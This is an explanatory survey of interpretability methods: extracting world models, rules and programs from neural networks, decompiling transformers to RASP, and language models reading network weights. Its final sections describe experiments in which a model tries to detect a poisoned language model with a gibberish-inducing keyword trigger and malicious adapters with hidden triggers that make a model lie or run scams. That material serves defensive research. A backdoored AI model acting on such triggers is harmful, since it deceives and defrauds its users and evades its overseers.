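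The theorem is compatible with the taxi results, because a network that gets lost after a detour is not competent at a wide range of goals. It proves less than the paper's title may suggest, because it also applies to an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and situation, and Li and colleagues would not count such a table as a world model. Investigators therefore can't use the theorem to work out where in a network to look for a model, or whether the network uses anything like one when it acts. They also can't use it to learn the agent's own goals, since they supply the goals themselves.

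The investigator also has to supply the vocabulary, because the goals are formulas about named states and actions, which the agent must already understand. Someone who could write such formulas for an unfamiliar network would have solved much of the translation problem. Even then, some causal facts would be missing. If two variables change at the same time, the recovered probabilities generally don't show which one influences the other.

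### Choosing a target language

The target language determines what people can do with a translation. The main candidates differ in what they can express, whether a machine can run them and who can read them.

| Language | What it expresses well | Can a machine run it? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | Responses to situations | Yes | Most people, if the list is short |
| Finite automata | States and the steps between them | Yes | Most people if small, otherwise only software |
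| Programs | Any procedure a computer can carry out | Yes | Programmers |
| Causal graphs | Which variables influence which | Only with equations or probabilities added | People who know the subject |
| Planning languages | What actions require and change, and what goals require | Yes, with a planning program | Trained specialists |
| Natural language | Almost anything, often vaguely | Only through a person or a language model | Anyone who speaks it |

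The choice of language matters a lot in the taxi example. A list of if-then rules might need one rule for each intersection and destination, such as "at this corner, if you are going to the station, turn north". The automaton that Vafa and colleagues used has almost 21 million states for the same reason. A program could store the 9,846 streets once and use a short search routine to find a route between any two points. If the city closed a street, a programmer would delete one street from the program, but might have to correct thousands of rules in the list. Some researchers use more specialised programming languages, such as RASP, whose operations resemble those of a transformer.

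A causal graph is better suited to predicting the effects of a change. A graph showing that rain slows traffic and that slow traffic delays taxis could help predict what would happen if the city closed a bridge. It would not specify what a driver should do. A planning language describes each action by what it requires and what it changes. Driving from x to y requires the taxi to be at x and an open street to lead from x to y, and it leaves the taxi at y. A planning program can use these descriptions to find a route. The language can also express goals, as conditions that the final state must meet.

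An extracted behavioural rule, like the expert's rule about the faulty appliance, gives an action but not its effects. To translate the rule into a planning language, an investigator would also need to use the network's world model or the environment to find out what the action changes.

Natural language can cover what the formal languages leave out, but it is harder to test. For example, two people may disagree about whether a driver followed the instruction "avoid busy streets". One commenter on *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests that future AI systems could keep their world models in a mixture of natural language, equations and code, so that people could inspect most of them. The parts inside the system's language model would remain hard to read. A mixture seems more realistic than a single language, although someone would still have to check that the parts agree.

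### The Safeguarded AI language

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is supporting an attempt to design formal languages for world models. According to ARIA's *funded projects*, teams of people, and later AI systems, would use these languages to write world models, safety requirements and proofs, and to describe neural networks that control equipment. Each proof would show that a network meets its requirements in a given world model, and a computer could check the proof efficiently.

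The languages should represent different sources of uncertainty. They should also allow what ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* calls sound over-approximation, in which the model covers everything the real system could do and perhaps some things it could not. A proof that an accident cannot happen in the model then also holds for the real system.

Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised version of the programme's thesis, that the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA is now also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. ARIA describes the intended result of the language work, a dissertation-length definition, as something the teams have yet to produce.

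Such a language could give extraction a precise target, but the programme's approach does not depend on extraction. People can write the world model themselves and check a controller against it. The resulting proof depends on the accuracy of their model, and will not cover any equipment failure they leave out.

### Would a readable world model be enough?

Ruthenis argues that perfect access to an AI system's world model would be enough for alignment (making the system pursue what people intend), even if its plans and goals remained unreadable. People care about abstract things, such as whether someone is well or has been deceived, but developers usually have to train systems on things they can measure, such as whether a user clicks an approval button. If developers could read the world model, they could look for the relevant concept there and use it to define the system's target.

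*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes several ways to aim an AI system at a concept found in its world model. Developers could use the concept to train the existing system further. They could also keep only the world model and train a new decision-making component, so that the old system's goals would not carry over. With a better theory of planning, they might write that component by hand. The target could be human values, or something narrower, such as interpreting instructions as the person giving them intended.

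A commenter objects that a system can divide up the same world in many ways. Depending on its training, it may have several concepts that roughly match one human concept and none that match another. In Ruthenis's own example, someone can usefully classify people by country, profession or political movement, but a system that had learned only national categories could not recover "mathematician" from them. The commenter concludes that developers would have to influence how a system learns its world model, as well as read the result.

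In reply, a commenter who appears to be Ruthenis accepts that a system would learn only the levels of abstraction it can use, and that "human values" may be too muddled to find. He argues that other targets should be more definite, and that the objection otherwise amounts to denying the natural abstraction hypothesis, on which the essay depends. Another commenter disagrees with that last step because, even if the hypothesis is true, investigators can find a concept only if it is a natural one, the system has learned it accurately, and people can understand it. These conditions seem more likely to hold for trees and dogs than for human values.

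The Othello results support the objection. The networks often recovered the board only in enough detail to determine the legal moves, which was all their original training required. Similarly, a system trained to win people's approval might distinguish smiles from frowns and praise from complaints, but not people who are well from people who only appear to be. Investigators could then read every concept in its world model correctly and still not find the concept of being well, because the system never learned it.

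## Rules inferred from a network's behaviour

An investigator can extract a rule without knowing which concepts a network uses. The designer who noticed the rival chess program's early queen moves could have done so just by watching it play. Similarly, extraction methods based on behaviour run the network on many inputs, record its outputs and search for a short set of rules that reproduces them. Goals are harder to infer from behaviour than rules, because many goals can explain the same actions.

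### Fidelity and accuracy

Researchers began extracting rules from neural networks in the late 1980s. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorted the methods by how much of the network they use. "Decompositional" methods derive rules for each unit in the network and combine them. Later work that turns weights into programs takes a related approach. "Pedagogical" methods only query the network, and "eclectic" methods mix the two.

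The survey also set out four criteria for judging extracted rules, which Zhou (2004) restates in *Rule Extraction*. Fidelity is the share of test cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share in which they give the correct answer. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training runs classify the test cases alike. Comprehensibility depends on how many rules there are and how many conditions each has.

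Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network makes a mistake. If a network classifies 90% of cases correctly, rules with perfect fidelity copy all its mistakes and are also 90% accurate. Rules that are 95% accurate must disagree with the network in at least 5% of cases. Zhou therefore argues that someone who wants a readable replacement for the network should aim for accuracy, while someone who wants to understand the network should aim for fidelity, even if this makes the rules worse at the task.

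High fidelity may mean little on an easy task. If a network and an unrelated set of rules are each correct in 98% of cases, they must agree in at least 96%.

### Decision trees from queries

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in an answer. The usual way to build one is to split a set of examples again and again, which soon uses them up. With 303 heart patients, four even splits leave about 19 in each branch. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this problem by using a trained network to label as many additional cases as they needed. Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

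1. Run the network on the training examples and use its answers as labels.
2. Pick the branch with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive there.
3. Generate artificial cases that would arrive at this branch and run the network on them, until there are at least 1,000 cases to work with.
4. Add the question that best separates the network's answers. It may have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
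5. Repeat until each branch almost always gets a single answer or the tree has 15 questions.

Step 2 favours common situations. A branch that 30% of cases reach scores 0.03 if its fidelity is 90%. The algorithm handles it before a branch that only 2% of cases reach, which scores 0.01 even if it is wrong half the time.

On the heart disease data, the network was 84.5% accurate, a conventional decision tree 71.0%, and TREPAN's tree 81.8%. TREPAN's tree gave the same answer as the network in 94.1% of cases, a measure called fidelity. Across four tasks, its fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, and its trees averaged about 9 to 12 questions. TREPAN draws each feature of an artificial case separately, so some artificial patients may have combinations of features that no real patient has.

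### Trees that play games

Copying a policy, which chooses an action in each situation, is harder. If a tree learns only from games that the network played, it never sees the situations that its own mistakes lead to. VIPER, an algorithm introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), deals with this by having the network play the first round and the latest tree play every later one. In each round, the algorithm records what the network would have done in each situation, adds these examples to its collection and trains a new tree. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

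VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly. The weight of a situation s is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a. In the video game Pong, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large just before it reaches the paddle.

A simplified version of an example from the paper shows why this matters. A corridor has a large prize behind a door near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The network goes left and through the door. Following the rule "always go left" matches the network's behaviour everywhere except at the door, but wins nothing. Following "always go right" wins nearly as much as the network does, even though it differs from the network's behaviour almost everywhere.

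VIPER's tree for Pong had 769 nodes (questions and answers together) and achieved a perfect score. An earlier method that did not weight the training examples needed 7,967 nodes. A tree with one question and two possible answers was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. The Pong network worked from images, but Bastani and colleagues gave the tree numbers such as the ball's position and speed, so they chose the terms its rules could use.

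Small trees are also easier to verify. For a simplified version of Pong, a program searched for any starting position from which a 31-node tree could lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault. After the researchers added a question to the tree, the program proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof does not cover the network, which may have faults of its own.

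*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's extracted tree performs badly if no tree approximates the network well. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the trees can also grow too deep for a person to work through.

### From single steps to whole episodes

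Small disagreements add up over a long sequence of actions. Suppose that a set of rules agrees with a policy on 99% of single steps, and that an episode has 200 steps. If the disagreements are independent, the probability that the rules match the whole episode is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

To match 90% of episodes, the rules would need to agree with the policy on about 99.95% of steps.

Real disagreements between the rules and the network are unlikely to be independent. If every 200-step episode contained two, the rules would agree with the network on 99% of steps but never match a whole episode. If all the disagreements fell in one episode out of a hundred, the rules would match the other 99. Per-step agreement also depends on which situations the investigator tested. When the rules are used to choose moves, one wrong move may lead to situations that the network never reaches, where agreement could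 be much lower.

A mismatch does not always matter. The tree with one question kept the pole upright throughout every test, and many moves in Pong make no difference to the score. But in a task where one mistake can lose all later reward, the expected loss can grow with the square of the episode's length, because a longer episode has more chances for a mistake and more reward to lose after each one. Bastani and colleagues prove that the loss grows only in proportion to the length if the tree is accurate enough in the critical situations.

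### Rare inputs and targeted queries

Fidelity measured on random inputs is weak evidence of fidelity on rare ones. If the rules and the network agree on all of 1,000 random inputs, an investigator can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of inputs from the same source. But the sample has about a 90% chance of missing a situation that comes up once in 10,000 inputs. The 0.3% bound also doesn't apply to inputs from a different source, such as patients at another hospital.

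Investigators can narrow this gap by choosing inputs that are likely to expose a disagreement. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this for networks that read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal state after each symbol. They used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, to describe such a network as a finite automaton. Take a network trained to accept strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's:

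1. Run the network on the empty string. It accepts, since zero is even.
2. Try "a" and "b". The network rejects "a", so this string must lead to a new state. It accepts "b", which can stay in the first state for now.
3. Try "aa" and "ab". The network accepts "aa", so a second a can lead back to the first state. It rejects "ab", so b can leave the new state unchanged.
4. Propose an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd". Each a switches between them, and b changes nothing.
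5. Search for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.

If the network has learned the intended rule, it agrees with the automaton on every string. But a network that accepts everything except strings with exactly one a would have given the same five answers. This network accepts "aaa", but the automaton rejects it. L\* must then distinguish "no a's so far" from "two a's so far", since one more a leads to different answers. After a few more queries it proposes an automaton with three states (no a's, one a, and two or more), which matches this network exactly.

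Step 5 is the difficult one because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues built a second, rougher automaton by grouping the network's internal states into regions. When the two automata classified a string differently, they ran the network on it. If the network's answer differed from the L\* automaton's, they had a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, so they split one. The method therefore uses the network's internal states to choose queries. Even if the two automata end up agreeing, the network may still differ from both.

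The targeted search worked much better than random sampling on a network trained to recognise balanced brackets among ordinary letters. Within 400 seconds it produced an automaton that agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings and handled brackets nested eight deep. The automaton from random sampling agreed on 87.12% and handled brackets nested two deep, because random strings rarely contain balanced brackets. The targeted search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings.

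Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". The method could not produce a good automaton for this network, though. The last one it completed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. When a network's behaviour is complicated, extraction becomes slow and produces large automata.

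### Rules for language models

TREPAN, VIPER and this form of automaton learning are now mostly historical. More recent methods extract rules from transformers, usually using activations as well as outputs. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) identifies units that are more active for one class of inputs than for the others. It applies a threshold to turn each unit's activation into a yes-or-no condition, combines the conditions into rules, and then determines which input features make each condition true.

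On four small benchmarks, none of which involved a transformer, NeuroLogic's fidelity was between 90.3% and 92.7%, with an average of 3.6 to 10.8 rules. In one benchmark, which concerns two types of breast cancer, the extracted rules were correct for 90.7% of patients, slightly below the 91.3% baseline of always predicting the more common type.

Geng and colleagues also applied NeuroLogic to a transformer with 66 million parameters that sorts Twitter posts by emotion. The 114 rules they extracted from its last layer were 80.58% accurate, and the transformer itself was 80.59% accurate. The rules and the transformer would still disagree on almost 39% of posts if they made their mistakes on different ones, so these accuracies don't measure the rules' fidelity to the transformer.

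Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, report fidelity for language models they trained to classify texts. J-Miner translates activations from the middle and later layers into words from the model's own vocabulary. It selects the words whose presence best separates the model's decisions, then fits a rule to those decisions. The words don't have to appear in the text. For "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the active words included "worse" and "amazing". On average, 9.8% of activations matched a word in the text.

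The table shows the percentage of the model's decisions that different rules reproduced. The short rules use up to five conditions, or up to five per class when there are more than two classes. The longer rules add up weights for 16 words.

| Task | Most common answer | 16 words in the text | Up to 5 internal conditions | 16 internal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
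| Sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Hate speech (3 classes) | 47.7 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Voice commands (3 classes) | 33.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Voice commands (7 classes) | 14.0 | 81.7 | 86.5 | 86.3 |

The internal words help a lot with toxicity but very little with hate speech. On the six two-class tasks, one internal word reproduced 76.7% of decisions on average, and 16 reproduced 88.8%.

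The model's mistakes are a harder test, because rules cannot match them by being correct. On 281 mistakes in the two-class tasks, J-Miner's rules agreed with the model 66.2% of the time, while rules based on words in the text agreed 50.9% of the time, which is about chance. When Gao and colleagues refitted the rules' weights to the correct answers, the rules still matched 63.7% of the mistakes. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from the internal words rather than from fitting the weights to the model's decisions.

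Even rules with high fidelity can reach the network's conclusions by different reasoning, as Odense (2019) warns in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*. In a further experiment with J-Miner, Gao and colleagues kept the rules fixed but trained a small separate network to predict from the text which of the 16 internal words were active. With these predictions, the rules reproduced 91.1% of the model's decisions. When they also trained the small network to match the model's final answers, this rose to 93.3%, but it predicted the internal words less accurately. Comparing the two versions by fidelity alone would therefore favour the one that describes the model's internal activity less accurately.

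## Programs recovered from weights

Some researchers decompile a network, turning its weights into a program in a readable language, rather than fitting rules to its decisions. Each line of the program should correspond to a step in the network's computation. Nearly all successes so far involve small networks trained on one well-defined task, or networks whose weights came from a compiler or a language model instead of training.

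### A programming language for transformers

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as letters or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and every earlier one, then takes a weighted average of the information from those positions. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately.

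RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. "Select" compares positions to choose which ones to read from, "aggregate" averages the values at those positions, and elementwise operations transform the value at each position separately. A programmer can label each letter in a word with the letter before it by selecting the previous position and aggregating the letters. Because this selects only one position, the average is the letter at that position.

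Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and others published in 2023, translates RASP programs into transformer weights to provide test cases for interpretability methods. Researchers know which program a compiled network runs, so they can check whether a method finds it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that several projects have recovered RASP programs from Tracr's networks. But Tracr builds its networks to mirror RASP, and networks trained by gradient descent need not have that structure.

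### Networks built to be readable

In 2024, Eric Michaud and others published MIPS, an early method for trained networks. It worked on recurrent networks, which Weiss and colleagues described as automata. MIPS approximated a network's internal state with whole numbers, then used symbolic regression to find formulas for how the numbers changed.

Transformers are harder to treat this way. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores several features in overlapping directions, so that a single number in the list has no clear meaning. Their Discrete Transformer prevents the overlap by storing every variable as a single number in its own permanent place. An attention head can only copy one number from one position, and each small piece of an MLP usually takes two numbers and returns one. Early in training the network can blend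 many options for what to copy or combine, but the researchers gradually lower a "temperature" setting from 10 to 0.1, which forces each blend towards a single choice.

To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest recent value. They use symbolic regression to find a formula for each piece of the MLP. Then they work backwards from the output, replacing every variable with its definition until only the original inputs remain.

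In one task, the network had to report whether exactly one of the last two bits was 1. The raw program contained coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplified to

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

where xₜ is the current bit and xₜ₋₁ the previous one. If both bits are 1, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If only one of them is 1, the last term disappears and the result is 1.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also covered five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. The worst program, for a charged particle in a magnetic field, was right 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their symbolic regression could not express.

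Changing the design changed the program. For the larger of two numbers, the network normally learned

max(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = xₜ₋₁ + ReLU(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When the researchers removed the MLPs, the network learned an attention head that copied the larger number instead. Both programs give the same answers, so an investigator who only tested outputs could not have told which one a network was running.

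The Discrete Transformer gives up flexibility for this readability, much like OpenAI's sparse models. Each head copies from only one position at a time, so a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer. The method also cannot be applied to a transformer already trained in the ordinary way.

### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

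Huang and colleagues decompile small transformers that have the same basic design as GPT-2 and were trained by standard methods. They first rewrite the whole network as a program in D-RASP, their version of RASP, and then remove the parts the program doesn't need.

The program starts with two variables for each position i. The variable token(i) records which letter is there and pos(i) records the position itself. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the appropriate place. The first layer receives E·token(i) + P·pos(i), where E and P are tables of weights. An attention head in that layer computes how much position i should draw on position j from the score

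(E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E·token(j) + P·pos(j))

where Q and K are the head's own weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, which compare letter with letter, letter with position, position with letter, and position with position. Each term becomes one "select" line in the program.

This step makes the weights much easier to read because the letter-with-letter term uses the table EᵀQᵀKE, which has one row and one column for each letter of the alphabet. The network may store each letter as 256 numbers that mean nothing individually, but a reader can look up in this table how strongly an "a" draws on an earlier "b". Huang and colleagues do the same for the later layers, using a separate variable for each path that information can take.

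Layer normalisation gets in the way. This is a standard step that rescales a list of numbers x before the next component uses it:

(x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) · γ + β

Here x̄ is the average of the list, σ²(x) is its variance, ε is a tiny constant, and γ and β are fixed weights. The variance depends on the whole list, so the contributions of letters and positions can't be separated. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing the division with a fixed factor γ′, which leaves (x − x̄)γ′ + β, barely changes the network's behaviour. They call this the linear layer-norm assumption. They prove that if it holds exactly, the D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the network. They test whether it holds well enough for each network by fitting γ′ and comparing the outputs.

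### From sixteen million lines to three

An exact program can still be too long to be useful. The program for one transformer with four layers and four heads per layer had 16,201,616 lines. It begins with two variables, and each of the four heads in the first layer makes a new version of both, bringing the total to ten. The MLP then processes each of these separately, which doubles the total to 20. Every further layer also multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the last layer starts with 2,000. Each head in that layer needs a "select" line for every pair of variables, which adds 16 million lines (4 × 2,000²).

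Huang and colleagues shorten the program in three steps:

1. Prune it by intervention. They replace inputs to a line with zero or another constant and keep the change if the output stays nearly the same. An optimisation procedure tests many such cuts together, with a penalty for every connection it keeps. It starts with large groups of lines, so the researchers never have to write out all 16 million.
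2. Replace the MLPs with known operations from a library, such as "keep only the largest entry".
3. Replace the remaining tables with simple ones, such as "the same letter" or "one position back". If none fits, look for a table that consists mostly of zeros and whole numbers.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the final program matches the network on at least 90% of test inputs. This is a strict form of fidelity because the program must match every symbol of the network's answer. The 90% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and they say they chose it by common sense.

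The 16-million-line program came from a network that had learned to name the most frequent letter in a string. After pruning, three lines were left:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is "a b a c a", leaving aside the markers for its start and end. The empty brackets in line 1 mean that no position gets priority, so the line averages all five letters. The result is the share of each letter: 0.6 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.2 for c. Line 2 uses each letter's share as its score. Line 3 turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for the letter a gives

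e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.2 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.43

The other two letters get about 0.29 each, so the answer is a. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would make the program more confident but not change the answer. The program doesn't use the letters' positions, which makes sense because reordering the letters to "a a a b c" doesn't change which one is most frequent.

The program recovered from a one-layer network trained on the same task was initially 56 lines long, and pruning reduced it to an equivalent three lines. The two networks have very different weights but solve the task in the same way.

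### Which transformers could be decompiled

Earlier theoretical work had suggested that a transformer can handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues therefore trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the network that performed best on the longer inputs.

On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, the best network still worked on inputs longer than those in training, and the researchers could decompile all eight networks. They could not decompile the best networks for the other three tasks: copying strings with many repeated symbols, binary addition, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. They also trained networks to predict which symbols could come next in 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined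 by exact rules. Fourteen of these networks worked on longer inputs, and the researchers could decompile nine of the fourteen but none of the other three.

Some of the programs are easy to follow. One network copies lists in which no number appears twice. Its program labels each position with the number before it, then finds the position whose label matches the number it has just written. When copying "14 23 6 9", for example, after writing 23 it finds the position labelled 23, which contains 6, and writes 6. Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It allows a new opening bracket only while fewer than four are open, and allows the string to end only when every bracket is closed.

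Other programs are only partly readable. The sorting program contains an operation that matched nothing in the library. Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from its outputs for a dozen sample inputs, so their description of it is again a rule inferred from behaviour.

The method failed on five networks that worked on longer inputs, and in each case the linear layer-norm assumption did not hold. One of these networks had learned to recognize strings without three zeros in a row. The rule is simple to state, and the network followed it perfectly on the longer inputs, but the method produced no program. The method also failed for brackets nested up to three deep, although it worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A failed decompilation therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a simple procedure.

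Retraining the networks from different random starting points also weakened the link between whether a network could be decompiled and whether it worked on longer inputs. On one copying task, all ten networks worked on longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. On another task, none of the ten worked on longer inputs, but two could be decompiled. All ten networks for finding the most frequent letter decompiled to the same program, even though pruning had left seven different patterns of connections.

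A network that fails on long inputs might still follow a simple program on short ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 symbols and poor beyond 100. When they compared programs and networks only on the shorter inputs, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, replacing the layer normalisation still destroyed almost all agreement. These networks produced correct answers in some more complicated way, perhaps with a collection of local heuristics.

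Huang and colleagues do not claim that their method works on large language models, and they think a short RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model. Each of their networks learned a single artificial task, whereas a language model learns grammar, facts and many kinds of problem-solving from extremely varied text. Most current language models also encode positions differently from the networks in this study. A language model may still contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found attention heads in language models that copy text in the same way as the program for "14 23 6 9". No one has tested whether decompilation can isolate such parts.

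### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, researchers began reporting experiments in which a language model reads a network's weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as plain text, without any tools. Astra correctly identified, with 99% confidence, that the network had learned to play Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra also repaired faulty networks and wrote others from scratch. Takehi and colleagues call this "weight-space programming" and describe the models' abilities as well beyond what they would expect from humans or conventional algorithms.

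Two critiques appeared within days. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the experiments rely on different techniques. The only networks Astra handled from raw numbers alone were small, and it used Python for every language model. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the release of complete logs but notes that some claims rest on three or four correct answers. The table uses details from both critiques and leaves out the networks Astra wrote from scratch.

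| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Weights as text | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Weights as text | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | 172,000 | Weights as text, one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name the language a text model learned | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct |
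| Pick out the model trained to flatter | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Same, with more information | 270 million | Python, attention patterns on chosen texts | 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Python, 50 batches of practice problems | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The mathematics result attracted the most attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the activations and changed 131,072 weights to suppress it, which reduced the share of answers that hit the limit from 93% to 33%. As Maier notes, the change removed an obstacle but did not add mathematical ability, and the same approach barely helped a model that rarely repeated itself.

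Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes activations in a chosen direction. Astra found the direction by comparing short texts with and without repetition. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have done the same. This makes the result less mysterious, but it is still useful because Astra located and removed a cause of an unwanted behaviour. Astra did this by experimenting on the model, not by reading a program out of its weights. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for such tasks, concludes that language models still lack the precision to make targeted repairs without serious side effects.

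### Layout without mechanics

The networks' inputs make it easier to work out a game from 17,253 numbers. Each input stands for one cell of a ten-by-ten board and one labelled type of object, such as "agent" or "obstacle". Goedecke used three lines of Python to measure how strongly the first layer responds to each cell, and plotted the results as a heatmap. Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is also visible. If an object never appears in a cell during training, gradient descent doesn't change the weights for that input, and they stay small. The heatmap therefore roughly shows where objects appeared during training.

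A network's shape can hint at its dataset before anyone looks at the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs suggest CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tested how far the reading goes. In a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models fell to chance, so they were using the weights and not just guessing. The researchers then trained networks on three other games and asked Astra about each network three times:

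- In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to one of nine holes and hits a mole by choosing to stay still. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but thought the player collected moles by stepping on them.
- In a reversed Space Invaders, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fires at it. Astra described moving down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, but never noticed that the ship fires the hazards. It called the game Frogger every time.
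- In a shooting game, the player stays in the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra worked this out once, reasoning that these actions had strong weights and so must do something other than move the player. In the other two attempts it thought the player caught the targets. It never noticed that missed shots wrap around the screen and can hit the player.

These readings recover where the objects are but little about what the actions do. A planning program written in a world-model language would need both.

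The same gap appeared when Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could find sabotage. They trained two language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned one so that a keyword made it produce gibberish. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run any code. It identified the poisoned model in all ten attempts when the poison was mixed in throughout training. When the poison came only at the end, it succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.

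Astra gave wrong reasons even for its correct answers. In the first test, it identified some rarely used tokens as the trigger because they showed signs of training. Those signs probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the model's whole vocabulary. In the second test, it usually concluded that the model had been trained to stop early.

In a harder test, Astra compared pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. One adapter in each pair gave the model a harmless personality, and the other made it lie or run scams. Astra chose the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases, but did no better than chance when the malicious adapter had a hidden trigger. It didn't identify a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these tests. Detecting a malicious adapter could still help investigators decide which model to examine, but it doesn't give them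 a rule to check or remove.

### Why compiled networks are easier to read

The closest result to full extraction comes from a Breakout network whose weights Astra wrote directly, without training. It wrote them in a single reply, from a description of the game and its source code. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately and asked each to translate them into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were instructed not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

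The two models also gave the same explanation of the network. Two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. This explanation matches the design notes Astra produced when it wrote the weights.

The readers' programs also matched much weaker Breakout networks that other language models had written, including one that scored only 1 point, compared with about 503 for Astra's. This suggests that the readers weren't just using their knowledge of the game to write a sensible Breakout program. Astra and Opus could also decompile Astra's network without being told anything about the game.

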